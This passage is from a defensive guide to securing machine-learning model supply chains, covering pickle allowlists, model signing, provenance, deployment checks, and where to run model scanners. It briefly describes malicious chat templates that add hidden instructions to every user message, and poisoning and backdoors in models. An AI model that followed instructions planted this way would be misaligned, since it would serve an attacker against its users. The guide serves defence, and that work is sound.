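Separating imports from calls keeps the list of permitted calls, which are more dangerous, short. For YOLOv11, a library for finding objects in images, PickleBall permitted 1,816 imports but only 61 calls. When a file requests an import outside the list, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises a security error only if something later uses it. This lets a model load even if it contains, for example, a leftover training setting.

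Generating the allowlist took a median of 14 seconds per library on a laptop, so a pipeline could regenerate it at every library update. But the researchers first had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand, because their analysis software couldn't read all of it.

### Harmless models that won't load

Kellas and colleagues tested weights-only mode and PickleBall on 84 malicious models and 252 harmless ones. Both blocked every malicious model, but weights-only mode also blocked 95 of the harmless models (37.7%), and PickleBall blocked 51 (20.2%).

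The refusals were concentrated in a few libraries:

| Library | Harmless models tested | Weights-only refusals | PickleBall refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv11 (object detection) | 51 | 51 | 36 |
| YOLOv5 (object detection) | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| flair (text labelling) | 18 | 18 | 1 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 14 | 4 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| The other 11 libraries | 149 | 0 | 0 |

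The overall percentages therefore depend heavily on how many YOLO models the sample contains. Without the two YOLO libraries, PickleBall's refusal rate falls to 3.7% (7 of 189 models) and weights-only mode's falls to 16.9% (32 of 189).

Most of PickleBall's failures also look fixable. The researchers traced the YOLO failures to inconsistent names. The allowlist has `yolov5.models.common.Conv`, while the file uses `models.common.Conv`. A tool could treat the two as the same, but it would have to make sure that `models` refers to the right library on that machine.

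The researchers' sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files is a better guide to how weights-only mode fares in everyday use. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function outside PyTorch's default allowlist. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

The agencies' "rarely" is fair if it refers to the share of all models, especially since so many now come in safetensors. But a restricted loader that fails on one model from a library tends to fail on most of that library's other models. A bank that classifies text with common models might never notice the restriction, but a factory that runs YOLO models on its cameras would run into it immediately.

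Adding the missing names to the allowlist isn't always a good solution. Qin and colleagues point out that some YOLO models need `getattr`, which fails the criteria for Fickling's allowlist. Allowing it for one such model would weaken the loader for every file the program opens.

Library maintainers can also turn the restriction off, as flair does so that its own models load. Users of flair's English name-recognition model, which has had more than a million downloads, may therefore wrongly assume that PyTorch's default protects them. PickleBall loaded this model and all but one of the other flair models.

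An allowlist could also let an attack through. An attacker might combine permitted functions, or pass them unusual arguments, to do something their makers never intended. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on PickleBall, but left open whether one is possible. The 84 malicious models can't settle this, because the people who made them had no reason to design around a defence that few people used.

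### Code beside the weights

Safetensors and restricted loaders protect users while the weights load, but not from Python code that comes with the model. Hugging Face's libraries run code from a repository only if the user turns on an option called `trust_remote_code`. Anyone who needs a model with custom code has to turn it on, and a safe weight format then gives little protection.

In 2026 researchers found that the safeguard could fail even for users who left the option off. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) described three high-severity flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models. The library checked for custom code at one point and loaded the code at another, so a malicious repository could pass the check and still run code. Zafran Security, which discovered the flaws, also reported a similar one in transformers,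 Hugging Face's main library for text models. Earlier, in June, *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) described a flaw that let malicious models run code.

Hugging Face fixed the diffusers flaws in version 0.38.0, released on 1 May, by moving the check to the step that loads the code. Before that, keeping an internal copy of a model wouldn't have been enough, because one variant also worked on local copies. An approved copy with no Python files, on a machine without internet access, would have been a better defence, because even a loader with a faulty check would have had no Python files to run.

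Chat templates are harder to leave out, since a chat model needs one. If the serving software doesn't confine a template properly, a malicious one might access functions outside it. A template can also do harm even when it is confined, for example by adding a hidden instruction to every user's message. Replacing the publisher's template with one the company has reviewed deals with both problems, but requires some testing.

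An intake policy that covers these gaps has to list every kind of file it accepts:

```
weights          safetensors only, with a valid layout
configuration    JSON only, with no reference to custom code
tokenizer        JSON only
chat template    must match a reviewed template
Python code      refuse, unless a reviewer approved this digest
pickle           send to the conversion job
anything else    refuse
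```

### How to sign and verify a model

None of these rules establishes who made a model, nor does a digest that the bank records at download. Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Signing is for the bad days* that a stored digest shows that the bytes haven't changed since you recorded it, but "it can't tell you whether they were ever the right bytes".

The fake Privacy Filter repository shows how checking a digest differs from checking a signature. A company that recorded the fake's digest could have confirmed at each later step only that the files were unchanged. Requiring OpenAI's signature on any model presented as OpenAI's would have blocked the fake, provided OpenAI signed its models.

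The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way for organisations to check that models are authentic and untampered. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends OMS and explains the procedure in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). The publisher makes a manifest of file digests, much like the one in the bank's pipeline, and signs it. The signature goes in a separate file with the information needed to check it.

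Because OMS uses a separate file, it works with any model format. One signature over the manifest saves the recipient from checking dozens of signatures and prevents anyone from combining the weights of one signed version with the tokenizer of another.

The recipient first decides whether to trust the signer, then checks the signature and compares the files with the signed digests. With the OMS software, the command looks roughly like this:

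```
model_signing verify sigstore ./message-sorter \
    --signature model.sig \
    --identity releases@example.org \
    --identity_provider ISSUER
```

The identity is the most important line because Sigstore, the open-source signing service in this example, will issue a certificate to practically anyone with a suitable login. A pipeline that accepted any valid Sigstore signature would confirm only that somebody had signed the model.

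Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes two ways to sign a model. With ordinary keys, the publisher keeps a private key and distributes the matching public key. With "keyless" signing, the publisher logs in, receives a short-lived certificate and signs, and Sigstore records the event in a public log. Keyless signing leaves no long-lived key to steal, but verification normally requires access to Sigstore's public services, so disconnected networks tend to use ordinary keys.

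Verification also depends on where the recipient got the key. The instructions in NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* have the user download the model, signature and certificate from NVIDIA's own service, so someone who controlled that service could replace all three. It is safer to fetch the certificate once, confirm it through a separate channel and store it with the deployment policy.

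A signature should cover the whole model, since code and templates can be as dangerous as weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates that teams had not signed and concludes that signing and checking the entire bundle would have prevented it.

### Provenance and quantized copies

A signature on a manifest identifies the signer, and a provenance attestation adds a record of how the signer made the model. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for such attestations. Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that SLSA build provenance names the source repository, the commit and the automated workflow that built a package. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) also lists the builder's identity, the build parameters and the digests of every build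 dependency.

For the bank's message sorter, the "build" is the fine-tuning job. Its attestation could record the digests of the downloaded base model and the training data, the commit of the training script, and the machine that ran the job. If somebody later finds a problem in the base model, the bank can search its attestations for every model derived from it. CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) recommends signing the intermediate copies saved during training as well, and verifying each before the next stage. Different teams often handle the stages, so without these checks an insider with access to the storage between stages could change the weights unnoticed.

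SLSA and Sigstore don't record the route a file took after the build. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), if a publisher uploads one signed file to two registries, both copies have the same signature. This is mostly an advantage, because the recipient doesn't have to trust the registry. But a company that wants its servers to use only the internal registry needs a separate rule.

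The bigger gap is that people often run a different file from the one the developer signed. Many users download a quantized copy, usually made by a third party, which stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Quantization breaks the original signature, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that every fine-tuning or quantization step needs new digests and a new signature. The third party can sign the copy, but that signature doesn't prove that the copy was made from the developer's weights.

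To check that, somebody has to repeat the quantization and see whether it produces the same bytes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, 198 of which contained weights. None recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the process reliably. One reason is that GGUF has no field for the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings. Only 19 model descriptions named the release of the quantization software.

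However, outsiders can sometimes reproduce the files. In four repositories that disclosed most of their inputs, Liu and Tsai could reproduce none of the standard 4-bit files from the published description alone. After they worked out two missing details, a compiler setting for rounding and the exact precision of each tensor, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on ordinary x86 processors. Another compiler setting made the results identical on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality. If publishers adopted that setting and recorded their inputs, outsiders could check most new files. Until then, a company that cares about this link can quantize the developer's signed weights itself and sign the result.

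When the bank converts a model from pickle to safetensors, the conversion job should likewise record the digest of the original file, the converter's version and the digest of the new file, and sign all three.

### Refusing unsigned models at deployment

On Kubernetes, an admission controller can approve or reject each workload before it starts. Companies already use them to refuse unsigned container images. Models are harder to check this way because the server often downloads the model after the controller has approved the workload.

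Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, compared the ways a model can reach a server in KServe, a widely used platform for running models on Kubernetes:

| How the model arrives | What fetches it | Can an admission check cover the files? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Container image in a helper container | Kubernetes' container software | Yes |
| Container image mounted as a folder | Kubernetes' container software | Yes, with extra configuration |
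| Container image unpacked by KServe (under review in July 2026) | KServe's downloader | No |
| Cloud storage or Hugging Face | KServe's downloader | No |

In the last two cases, the controller receives an address but not the files that will later be downloaded from it. KServe's downloader is the first component to handle the files, so Kliukovkin proposed that it verify them. As of July 2026, this was still a proposal to KServe's developers. An existing add-on, which Red Hat also ships, can insert a verification step into workloads that carry a certain label. That step checks files already on the server's disk, and someone has to remember to add the label.

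Under the proposal, the downloader has two modes. In "enforce" mode, the model doesn't start if the signature is wrong or missing, or if the verifier crashes. Refusing models with no signature is essential, because an attacker who can change files in cloud storage can also delete the signature. In "warn" mode, the model starts anyway and the platform reports the problem. Kliukovkin intends this mode only for a limited migration period and doesn't count it as a security control.

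Verification doesn't have to slow deployment much. For a 140 GB model, calculating the digest during the download added less than 0.1% to the time, while a separate pass afterwards added 53%. Kliukovkin didn't measure the signature check itself, but that check doesn't take longer for larger models.

A deployment rule also has to specify which model to accept. Otherwise an attacker could substitute an older version with a known fault, or another model by the same publisher, and the signature would still be valid. Kliukovkin would therefore tie the rule to the model's name and, where possible, its version. The check happens only once, at startup, so it doesn't detect later changes by another program on the server.

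Once a pipeline can verify signed statements, it can use them to enforce other rules. CoSAI suggests that a deployment policy might ban pickle. In *AI-BOM at Admission*, Mikhalev (2026) demonstrated a cluster that refused a correctly signed model because of the licence listed in its bill of materials.

### Who signs models in 2026

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs models in its Granite family but describes the feature as experimental and warns that it may change. OpenSSF worked with Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing data and models, on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of the signing software, which can sign a model with one command.

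Signatures seem to be rare on Hugging Face, where most downloads take place. The developer of *modelvet*, a small tool that checks for them, calls model signing "essentially unadopted" there. That is one programmer's impression, not a count, but Kliukovkin likewise found that signatures still had to be checked by hand at deployment.

A company that required a publisher's signature on every model would therefore probably have to refuse most of the models its staff want. For now, the realistic option is to sign approved copies at intake, as the bank's pipeline does. The company's signature doesn't prove who made the model, but it still protects against later tampering. If the publisher has also signed the model, the company can check that signature at intake.

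### Valid signatures on harmful models

The usual objection to signing is that malware can have a valid signature. A signature shows who published a file and that the file hasn't changed since, but the publisher may be malicious or careless, or may have built on somebody else's poisoned model. In their advice on training data, the eight agencies similarly caution that digests and signatures don't reveal changes made before publication.

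Attackers with stolen credentials can also produce valid signatures. Nesbitt notes that when a software registry signs uploads, a release pushed with a stolen password gets the same signature as a real one. Automatic signing at upload, as in the Kaggle prototype, could have this weakness. Keyless signing uses short-lived certificates, but Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a Sigstore flaw that could turn one stolen login token into permanent signing access.

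Supporters of signing mostly accept this. CoSAI states that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. It argues for signing because it makes publishers accountable. A signed claim has a named author, and if the claim turns out to be false, the company can stop trusting that author and find everything else they signed. To get past a policy that requires a trusted signature, an attacker has to compromise a trusted publisher, which is usually harder than opening a new account with a convincing name.

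The protection a signature check provides depends on how many signers the company trusts. If it trusts only five publishers that guard their keys well, the check rules out nearly all of the people who might want to plant malware. But the list soon offers little protection if staff add a name whenever a check blocks them. Either way, the company still needs the first scan, because a signature check doesn't examine the contents of the file.

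### What remains for the scanner

| Measure | What a scan no longer needs to do | What still needs checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept only safetensors weights | Search the weights for dangerous imports | The file's layout; Python code, configuration and templates; backdoors |
| Convert pickle in an isolated job | Clear the original for use elsewhere in the company | The converted weights, which hidden code may have altered |
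| Load pickle through an allowlist | Recognise every known attack before loading | Programs that switch the restriction off; names that staff add to the list |
| Verify the publisher's signature | Look for tampering between publisher and company | Everything the publisher put in the files |
| Sign the approved copy at intake | Repeat the same scan after each internal copy | Old approvals, whenever the scanner gets new rules |
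| Record provenance | Rescan every model after an incident in one base model | The models derived from that base model |

For a typical text model in safetensors, these measures reduce the intake scan to a few small files, most of which a person could read. The pickle scanner is still needed for exceptions, such as the YOLO models that neither restricted loader would open.

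## Scanning in a vendor's cloud or inside the organisation

The bank still needs a scanner for the files that safe formats and signatures don't cover, and it has to decide where to run it. It can choose among four arrangements:

- Rely on the scans that Hugging Face and its partners run on the public hub.
- Upload the model to a scanning service in a vendor's cloud.
- Run the scanner inside the perimeter and send only its results to the vendor (hybrid scanning).
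- Keep both the scanner and its results inside, with no link to the vendor (disconnected scanning).

Even if the weights stay inside the organisation, a scan can send out file names, digests, findings and telemetry (automatic reports on how customers use a product). It may also need a password for the vendor's service, and it needs a source for its rules.

| What moves | Public hub | Vendor's cloud | Hybrid | Disconnected |
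| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Come in with the download | Go out, unless the vendor can fetch a public copy | Stay inside | Stay inside |
| File names | Already public | Go out | Usually go out with the results | Stay inside |
| Digests | Already public | The vendor can calculate them | May go out with the results | Stay inside |
| Findings | Anyone can read them on the hub | The vendor holds them | Go out | Stay inside |
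| Credentials | None for most public models | A key for the service | A key for the service | A licence, for commercial products |
| Telemetry | Download requests | Every use of the service | Depends on the product | None, if the network blocks it |
| Rule updates | The hub applies them | The vendor applies them | Come in over the network | Staff carry them in |

Digests are the least sensitive of these. A public model's digest identifies it to anyone who has the same file. A private model's digest doesn't reveal the weights, but the vendor could use it to recognise a copy of the file found elsewhere.

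### Relying on the public hub

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the company scans every file in a repository with the open-source antivirus program ClamAV each time the owner commits a change. Cisco has announced that it will provide this scanning for all public files, using an updated version of ClamAV. Protect AI's commercial scanner, Guardian, also checks the files in public repositories, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, and Hugging Face displays results from JFrog's scanner.

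For a public model, the bank discloses almost nothing under this arrangement. Hugging Face learns from the download request that somebody at the bank wants the model. The bank can read several scanners' results without running any of the scanners itself.

However, a file without a warning may not have passed a scan. A file with no ClamAV badge may be waiting in the queue, or its scan may have failed. In the survey by Qin and colleagues, about 7% of the pickle models had no valid result from Hugging Face's pickle scan. A gate that relies on the hub should therefore treat a missing result as an ERROR and try again later.

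The hub is also little use for the model that the bank fine-tunes on its customers' messages. The bank would have to upload the model to a public repository for Guardian to scan it, and it would be very reluctant to make that model public.

### What a vendor's cloud offers

If a customer uploads a model to a vendor's service, the vendor receives everything in the files, including the weights. Public models may not need an upload. For example, Palo Alto Networks lets customers submit the web address of a public Hugging Face repository, but they have to download private repositories and scan them as local files.

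The best argument for a hosted service is that its rules are always current. When a vendor discovers a new attack, it can write a rule and apply it to every customer's next scan without the customers installing anything. The vendor also sees far more models than any one company does. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories by 1 April 2025. That figure measures how much material the company can learn from, not how accurate its scanner, Guardian, is. Guardian also draws on reports from Huntr, a community of researchers who earn rewards for finding flaws.

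Shared intelligence is most useful for public models, because many customers download the same files and one warning can protect them all. Nobody else has the bank's fine-tuned model, so no other customer can have reported it. The bank would still benefit from rules the vendor wrote after attacks on others, but it could import those rules without uploading the model.

A hosted console also lets security staff see results from every team in one place. Microsoft's console can link a finding in a container image to the pipeline that built the image and the services that run it. A company that keeps its results in a local database would have to build those links itself.

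Vendors that sell isolated scanners may still steer customers towards the cloud. HiddenLayer's *Airgap Getting Started* recommends the company's hosted service to anyone who can use it, and reserves the air-gapped edition, which runs on networks with no outside connection, for specific environments. HiddenLayer has commercial reasons to prefer the hosted service, but the air-gapped edition also has different features and needs more preparation.

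For a company that already stores its models with a cloud provider, scanning them there adds no new supplier. But the provider's scanner may not cover every model. As of June 2026, Microsoft's weekly scan excluded machine-learning workspaces and registries behind a private link. Microsoft recommends that customers close their workspaces to the public internet and use private connections, so customers who follow that advice lose the scan. The scan was also unavailable in Azure Government, Microsoft's separate cloud for US public bodies, according to the company's support table.

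The private-link exclusion probably still applies. In February, *Microsoft Defender for Cloud Customer Newsletter* (Lee, 2026) announced a preview of private connections between Defender for Cloud and customers' workloads, but the June documentation still listed the exclusion. Microsoft announced new Defender features in November, but none of the four headline changes concerned model files (Microsoft, *Ignite 2026*, 2026). An affected customer can instead run Microsoft's command-line scanner on a machine inside its network. The scanner accepts a path to a local model and then uploads its results, so this is a form of hybrid scanning.

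### Why some models stay inside

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without paying for its training, so companies often treat weights as trade secrets. Weights can also contain traces of the training data, which in the bank's case is its customers' messages. Palo Alto Networks' *Local Scan AI Models Directly from Cloud Storages* recommends local scanning for proprietary models, for models that contain sensitive data, and for organisations whose policies forbid sending model files outside. Laws and contracts can also dictate where an organisation scans its models.

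Attackers can also breach the scanning vendor. A service that holds uploads from many customers is an attractive target because one break-in could expose all their models. The extent of the exposure depends largely on how soon the vendor deletes the files, so a customer should agree on a deletion deadline before the first upload.

An attack in March 2026 showed how far a breach at a scanner's supplier can spread, although it involved software that customers run themselves. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), an attacker with stolen credentials published a malicious version of Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source security scanner, on 19 March. The attacker also took over Trivy's ready-made step for GitHub pipelines and redirected 76 of its 77 version tags to malware that steals credentials. Aqua Security removed the malicious files the same day and published safe versions on 20 March.

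That was too late for at least one other security company, Checkmarx, which identified a breach on 23 March and traced it to the Trivy attack (Checkmarx, 2026). It believes the attackers probably used credentials stolen through Trivy to get into its GitHub repositories, from which they published malicious files.

The Trivy attack is sometimes a better argument for isolating the scanner than for self-hosting it. Running the scanner in their own pipelines didn't protect customers, because those pipelines held passwords and could reach the internet. In a scan job with no passwords and no outside connection, the malware would have had little to steal and no way to send it. Pinning a version tag wouldn't have helped, because the attacker moved the tags, but a full commit ID would have kept pointing to the original code.

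### Hybrid scanning

Hybrid scanning keeps the model files inside the organisation and still gives the security team a console hosted by the vendor. HiddenLayer's *Hybrid and Disconnected Modes* describes a hybrid mode in which a program called the orchestrator runs in the customer's own data centre or cloud account. The orchestrator accepts a scan request, starts a separate job to scan the model, collects the results and sends them to HiddenLayer's console, without ever sending HiddenLayer the model files.

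To send the results, the orchestrator needs a client ID, a client secret and a tenant ID (the customer's account number). It also needs permission to reach two outside addresses, one for logging in and one for delivering results. The customer must fill in the delivery address in HiddenLayer's sample settings for Europe, but it is optional in the US version. A European customer who copies the US settings could send its results to the US by mistake.

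Protect AI added a similar arrangement to Guardian in April 2025. Protect AI's *Introducing Guardian Local Scanning* (2025) describes a container that scans models in the customer's pipeline and returns a pass or fail result there. The detailed results and the audit record go to the customer's account in the hosted Guardian service.

Palo Alto Networks has since bought Protect AI and now sells model scanning as part of its Prisma AIRS product. The hybrid design remains. Customers can scan a folder on their own machine or a model in their own cloud storage, and Palo Alto Networks says sensitive models stay in the customer's environment during the scan. The sample code for a local scan still connects to the company's hosted service, which keeps a record of the scan.

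That record includes the model's address, the type of source and the outcome. Palo Alto Networks' web console, *Strata Cloud Manager*, also shows the model's file structure and lets staff review the findings for each rule. Customers can add a name and an author for the model ("production-classifier" and "ml-team" in the company's sample command) and attach up to 50 labels to the scan. Since customers can't delete a scan, it would be sensible to keep the names of secret projects out of file names, model names and labels.

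Findings can be more sensitive than names, because a list of the models that failed, with reasons, would help an attacker choose a target. Microsoft's scanner also looks for passwords and keys left in a model. If a scanner's report includes such a password, a hybrid set-up sends it to the vendor. A company can check for this before it allows any uploads by scanning a test model that contains a fake password and reading the report.

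Copies of a model can also build up inside the organisation. When Palo Alto Networks' client scans a model in cloud storage, it downloads the files to a cache folder and by default leaves them there. The weights then sit on a build machine that may have weaker access rules than the registry. Turning on the client's clean-up setting removes them.

For the bank, the main drawback of hybrid scanning is that the scanner needs a secret and an internet connection, and the earlier example pipeline withheld both from the scan job. The bank could keep that protection if the scan job wrote its report to a file and a second job, which holds the secret, removed sensitive fields and sent the rest. This works only if the product lets customers separate scanning from sending the report.

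### Disconnected scanning

HiddenLayer's disconnected mode keeps all data, including scan results, inside the customer's environment. The orchestrator stores the results in a local Redis database, and staff read them through logs, an API or tools they build themselves. The hosted console isn't available because it has no data to show. If the customer's rules also forbid cloud storage, HiddenLayer suggests MinIO, a storage program that can run on the customer's own servers.

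Customers on disconnected networks can install HiddenLayer's separate air-gapped edition, which includes a copy of the console that runs inside the closed network. The scanner can report to this console or run alone. This edition may lack some features. When HiddenLayer introduced a feature for tracing a model's ancestry in August 2025, it was available only in hosted and hybrid deployments, according to the company's *Model Scanner Release Notes*.

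Simpler tools can do the same job with less equipment. HiddenLayer's command-line scanner reads models from one local folder and writes its results to another. A company can also build an offline scanner entirely from open-source programs such as ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling, if it has someone to maintain them.

Installation on a closed network can be awkward because scanners often download components from the internet. HiddenLayer's *Model Scanner API* describes a scanner that can run without internet access, but its installer downloads components from Quay, an online registry for container images. The air-gapped edition avoids this by using a single package. According to *Airgap Installation*, the customer uses a licence number to download the package on a connected machine, then transfers it to the closed network.

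Pipeline software can also depend on an outside connection. GitLab's security scanners come as container images, and a connected installation checks GitLab's website for the latest versions. GitLab's *Offline deployments* tells administrators of closed networks to turn off these checks and point each scanner to an internal image store. If they miss one of these changes, the scan job may fail before reading any files.

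### "Local" scans that send data out

Vendors call a scanner "local" if it reads the file on the customer's machine, but the analysis may continue elsewhere. For example, DITTO, the research scanner from Qin and colleagues, reads the pickle file locally. By default, it then sends an extract through DeepInfra, an outside service, to the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash for a verdict.

The extracts are small, averaging 96 KB in the researchers' tests, with a maximum of 648 KB. They contain the names of functions and classes, the values passed to them and the links between steps. For one YOLO model, the extract showed that the file used `getattr` to fetch the `forward` method of a module called `Detect`. Disclosing this is harmless for a public model, but similar details from a private one could reveal an unreleased design. An extract from a PyTorch file probably contains few weights, because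 such files normally store their tensors outside the pickle instructions. Other pickle files can store tensors among the instructions.

Qin and colleagues warn users to consider the language model provider's data policies before scanning sensitive models. DITTO can also work with other language models, so a company could host one inside its own network. It could also host the default, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is an open model. If the company picks a smaller model to save on hardware, it will have to test the scanner again, because the choice of language model affects the verdicts.

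A scanner described as "airgapped" can still need a connection. Xygeni's *Airgapped (Offline) Scanning* describes a code scanner that uploads nothing during a scan and writes encrypted reports. To read a report, the customer must unlock it on a connected machine, and Xygeni meters these unlocks. The report's contents stay with the customer, but staff on a network with no connection at all could run scans and not be able to read the findings there.

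HiddenLayer's use of "hybrid" varies too. In the documentation for its air-gapped edition, a "hybrid" set-up of the tool that monitors running models reports to a console inside the closed network. In the standard scanner documentation, "hybrid" means results go to HiddenLayer. A buyer who asks only for the mode's name could approve the wrong one.

The most reliable check is to run the scanner on a machine that blocks and records all outgoing traffic. The test should include a harmless model and a file that the scanner ought to flag. If the scanner can't return a result for both, it depends on an outside service. If it can, the traffic log may still show attempts to send data, which would succeed on a connected machine. The test is worth repeating with each new version.

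### Taking a model into an air-gapped network

An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet or to other networks, so people have to carry models in. Cloudera, which sells data and AI software, tells administrators to download models from Hugging Face or NVIDIA on specially connected machines, transfer the files by hand and upload them to the storage behind the internal registry. If the bank wanted to run its message sorter on such a network, it could add its checks to that route:

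1. Download one exact commit of the model to a staging machine that holds no bank data. Convert any pickle weights to safetensors in an isolated job.
2. Scan every file with the newest rules. The model is public, so the bank can use a vendor's cloud here as well as its own scanner.
3. List the path, size and SHA-256 digest of each file. On a separate machine, sign the list together with the scan results and the versions of the scanner and rules.
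4. Copy the files and the signed list to a drive that the bank uses only for bringing data in, or send them through a data diode, a device that lets data travel in one direction only.
5. On a quarantine machine inside, check the signature with a key that the bank installed earlier. Recalculate the digests and reject the delivery if any file is missing, changed or not on the list.
6. Scan the files again with the internal scanner.
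7. Sign the approved files with an internal key, copy them to the registry and erase the drive.

The signature in step 3 needs ordinary keys, not keyless signing, and the key that checks it must not be on the same drive as the model.

The digests already prove that the files are the ones the bank scanned outside, so a second scan with the same program and rules adds little. It mainly protects against a compromised staging machine, which is the most exposed part of the route and could produce a false report. The bank gets more from the second scan if it uses a different scanner inside, because a flaw in one product is less likely to affect the other.

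If the bank fine-tunes the model inside the air-gapped network, the new files never need to leave, so only the internal scanner will check them. That scanner's rules therefore matter most for models the bank makes itself.

### Updating rules without a connection

An isolated scanner detects only the attacks its makers had covered at its last update. With some products, the rules can't be updated separately from the program. HiddenLayer's release notes list new detections as part of new versions of its command-line scanner, so a customer may have to replace the whole program to get them. A new version of the program takes longer to test than a simple list of names would.

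Container scanning offers a working model for imports. Red Hat's *Air-gapped or disconnected deployments* describes a closed network that runs Clair, a scanner for container images. Staff maintain a second copy of Clair outside, let it collect data on known flaws, export that data and carry it in on offline media. A model scanner could receive its rules in the same way, in a signed package with a short description such as this invented one:

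```
product      example-scanner rules
version      212
issued       2 November 2026
expires      2 January 2027
files        path, size and SHA-256 of each file
signature    from the vendor's release key
```

The import job should check the package's version as well as its signature, and reject any version lower than the installed one. Otherwise, an old package with a valid signature could remove the rule that detects a new attack. The expiry date lets the scanner warn staff if imports have stopped. If a vendor doesn't sign its updates, the bank can sign them on its own staging side after checking their digest against one received through a separate channel.

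As with any scanner update, the bank runs the new rules on its known test files before they go live. It then rescans the models in the registry. Keeping the previous package lets the bank roll back if an update flags half its models. Rolling back should require an administrator's approval because it overrides the version check.

The import schedule determines how long new rules take to arrive. If the bank imports rules every *T* days and needs *d* days to transfer and test each package, the delay is *T*/2 + *d* days on average and *T* + *d* at most. With an import every 28 days and two days for transfer and testing, the delay averages 16 days and can reach 30. Weekly imports would cut the average to five and a half days, but staff would have to do the work four times as often.

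The bank can reduce the effect of this delay for downloaded models by keeping the public originals on the staging machine, rescanning them there every day with current rules, and sending a warning into the closed network if a verdict changes. This requires keeping a list outside the network of the public models used inside it, which some organisations would consider too revealing. Models made inside can't have a copy outside, so they have to wait for the next scheduled import of rules. When a vendor announces a serious attack that affects those models, the bank should import the new rules immediately.

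## What compliance rules ask for, and when a model may not leave

Companies that run a scanner inside their own network often give compliance as the reason. Whether a rule requires them to scan model files is a separate question from whether a rule restricts where they may send those files. A rule can require a scan without specifying where it takes place, and a privacy law can keep a model off a vendor's servers even if it doesn't mention scanning.

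How binding a compliance document is depends on its type. A law binds everyone within its scope, and a contract term binds the parties who signed it and often their subcontractors. A standard is voluntary until a law, contract or customer makes it compulsory, and advice is not binding.

### Texts that ask for a scan

The most explicit request is in a voluntary standard from NIST, the US government's standards institute. Its number is SP 800-218A, and it adds AI recommendations to NIST's older framework for secure software development. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, included four items that bear directly on scanning:

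| Item | Priority | What it covers | What the organisation must decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PW.4.4 | High | Scanning and testing acquired models for malicious content and vulnerabilities before use | Which tools and tests are enough |
| PW.7.2 | High | Scanning all models for malware, vulnerabilities and backdoors | The policy that the scans follow |
| RV.1.2 | Medium | Scanning and testing models frequently, mainly by automation, with periodic audits | How often |
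| PO.3.3 | Medium | Setting up tools to produce evidence of security practices | Which evidence to keep |

PW.4.4 matches the bank's intake scan. It also covers the model's integrity and provenance, and applies to acquired datasets and configuration as well as weights.

PW.7.2 also covers models that the organisation trained itself. It includes checking for backdoors, which a pickle scanner doesn't do, so a scanner can't satisfy the requirement alone. A company that runs only a pickle scanner should record that it hasn't checked for backdoors, so that nobody mistakes a pass for full coverage. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that some models may be too complex to inspect thoroughly.

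RV.1.2 sets no interval for scans, but a weekly registry scan would probably count as frequent, especially if the company also rescans after important rule updates. PO.3.3 gives an attestation about training data as its example of evidence, but a signed scan verdict serves the same purpose.

Booth and colleagues call the document a starting point and "not a checklist", and they expect organisations to adapt or omit items according to risk. It covers only generative AI and dual-use foundation models, large general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. It includes fine-tuning and building a model into other software, but excludes deployment and operation. A check at deployment would therefore fall outside its scope, and the bank's small message sorter may too.

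NIST wrote SP 800-218A to support an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation didn't itself withdraw the publication. Private organisations can still use it voluntarily, and a customer can make it binding by contract. SP 800-218A suggests that buyers and producers agree who is responsible for each task and how each party will attest to its work.

The eight-agency guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) is advisory. It suggests considering tools such as model scanners, but warns that the effectiveness of such tools can be hard to verify and that users should assess it themselves. It is firmer about records, saying that organisations should require and maintain an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) or equivalent documentation. An AIBOM is a machine-readable list of a model's components, data sources and dependencies.

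For the bank's message sorter, an AIBOM would list the base model, the fine-tuning data and the software libraries. It would help the bank trace a fault in the base model to the models built on it, as a provenance attestation would, but it wouldn't show whether any of the listed items is malicious.

The agencies also recommend a registry of specific model versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved. Each new version needs its own verification and testing before approval. A registry that approves "message-sorter" without a version number would not meet this recommendation, because the approval would also cover the next upload.

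### Binding rules about malware

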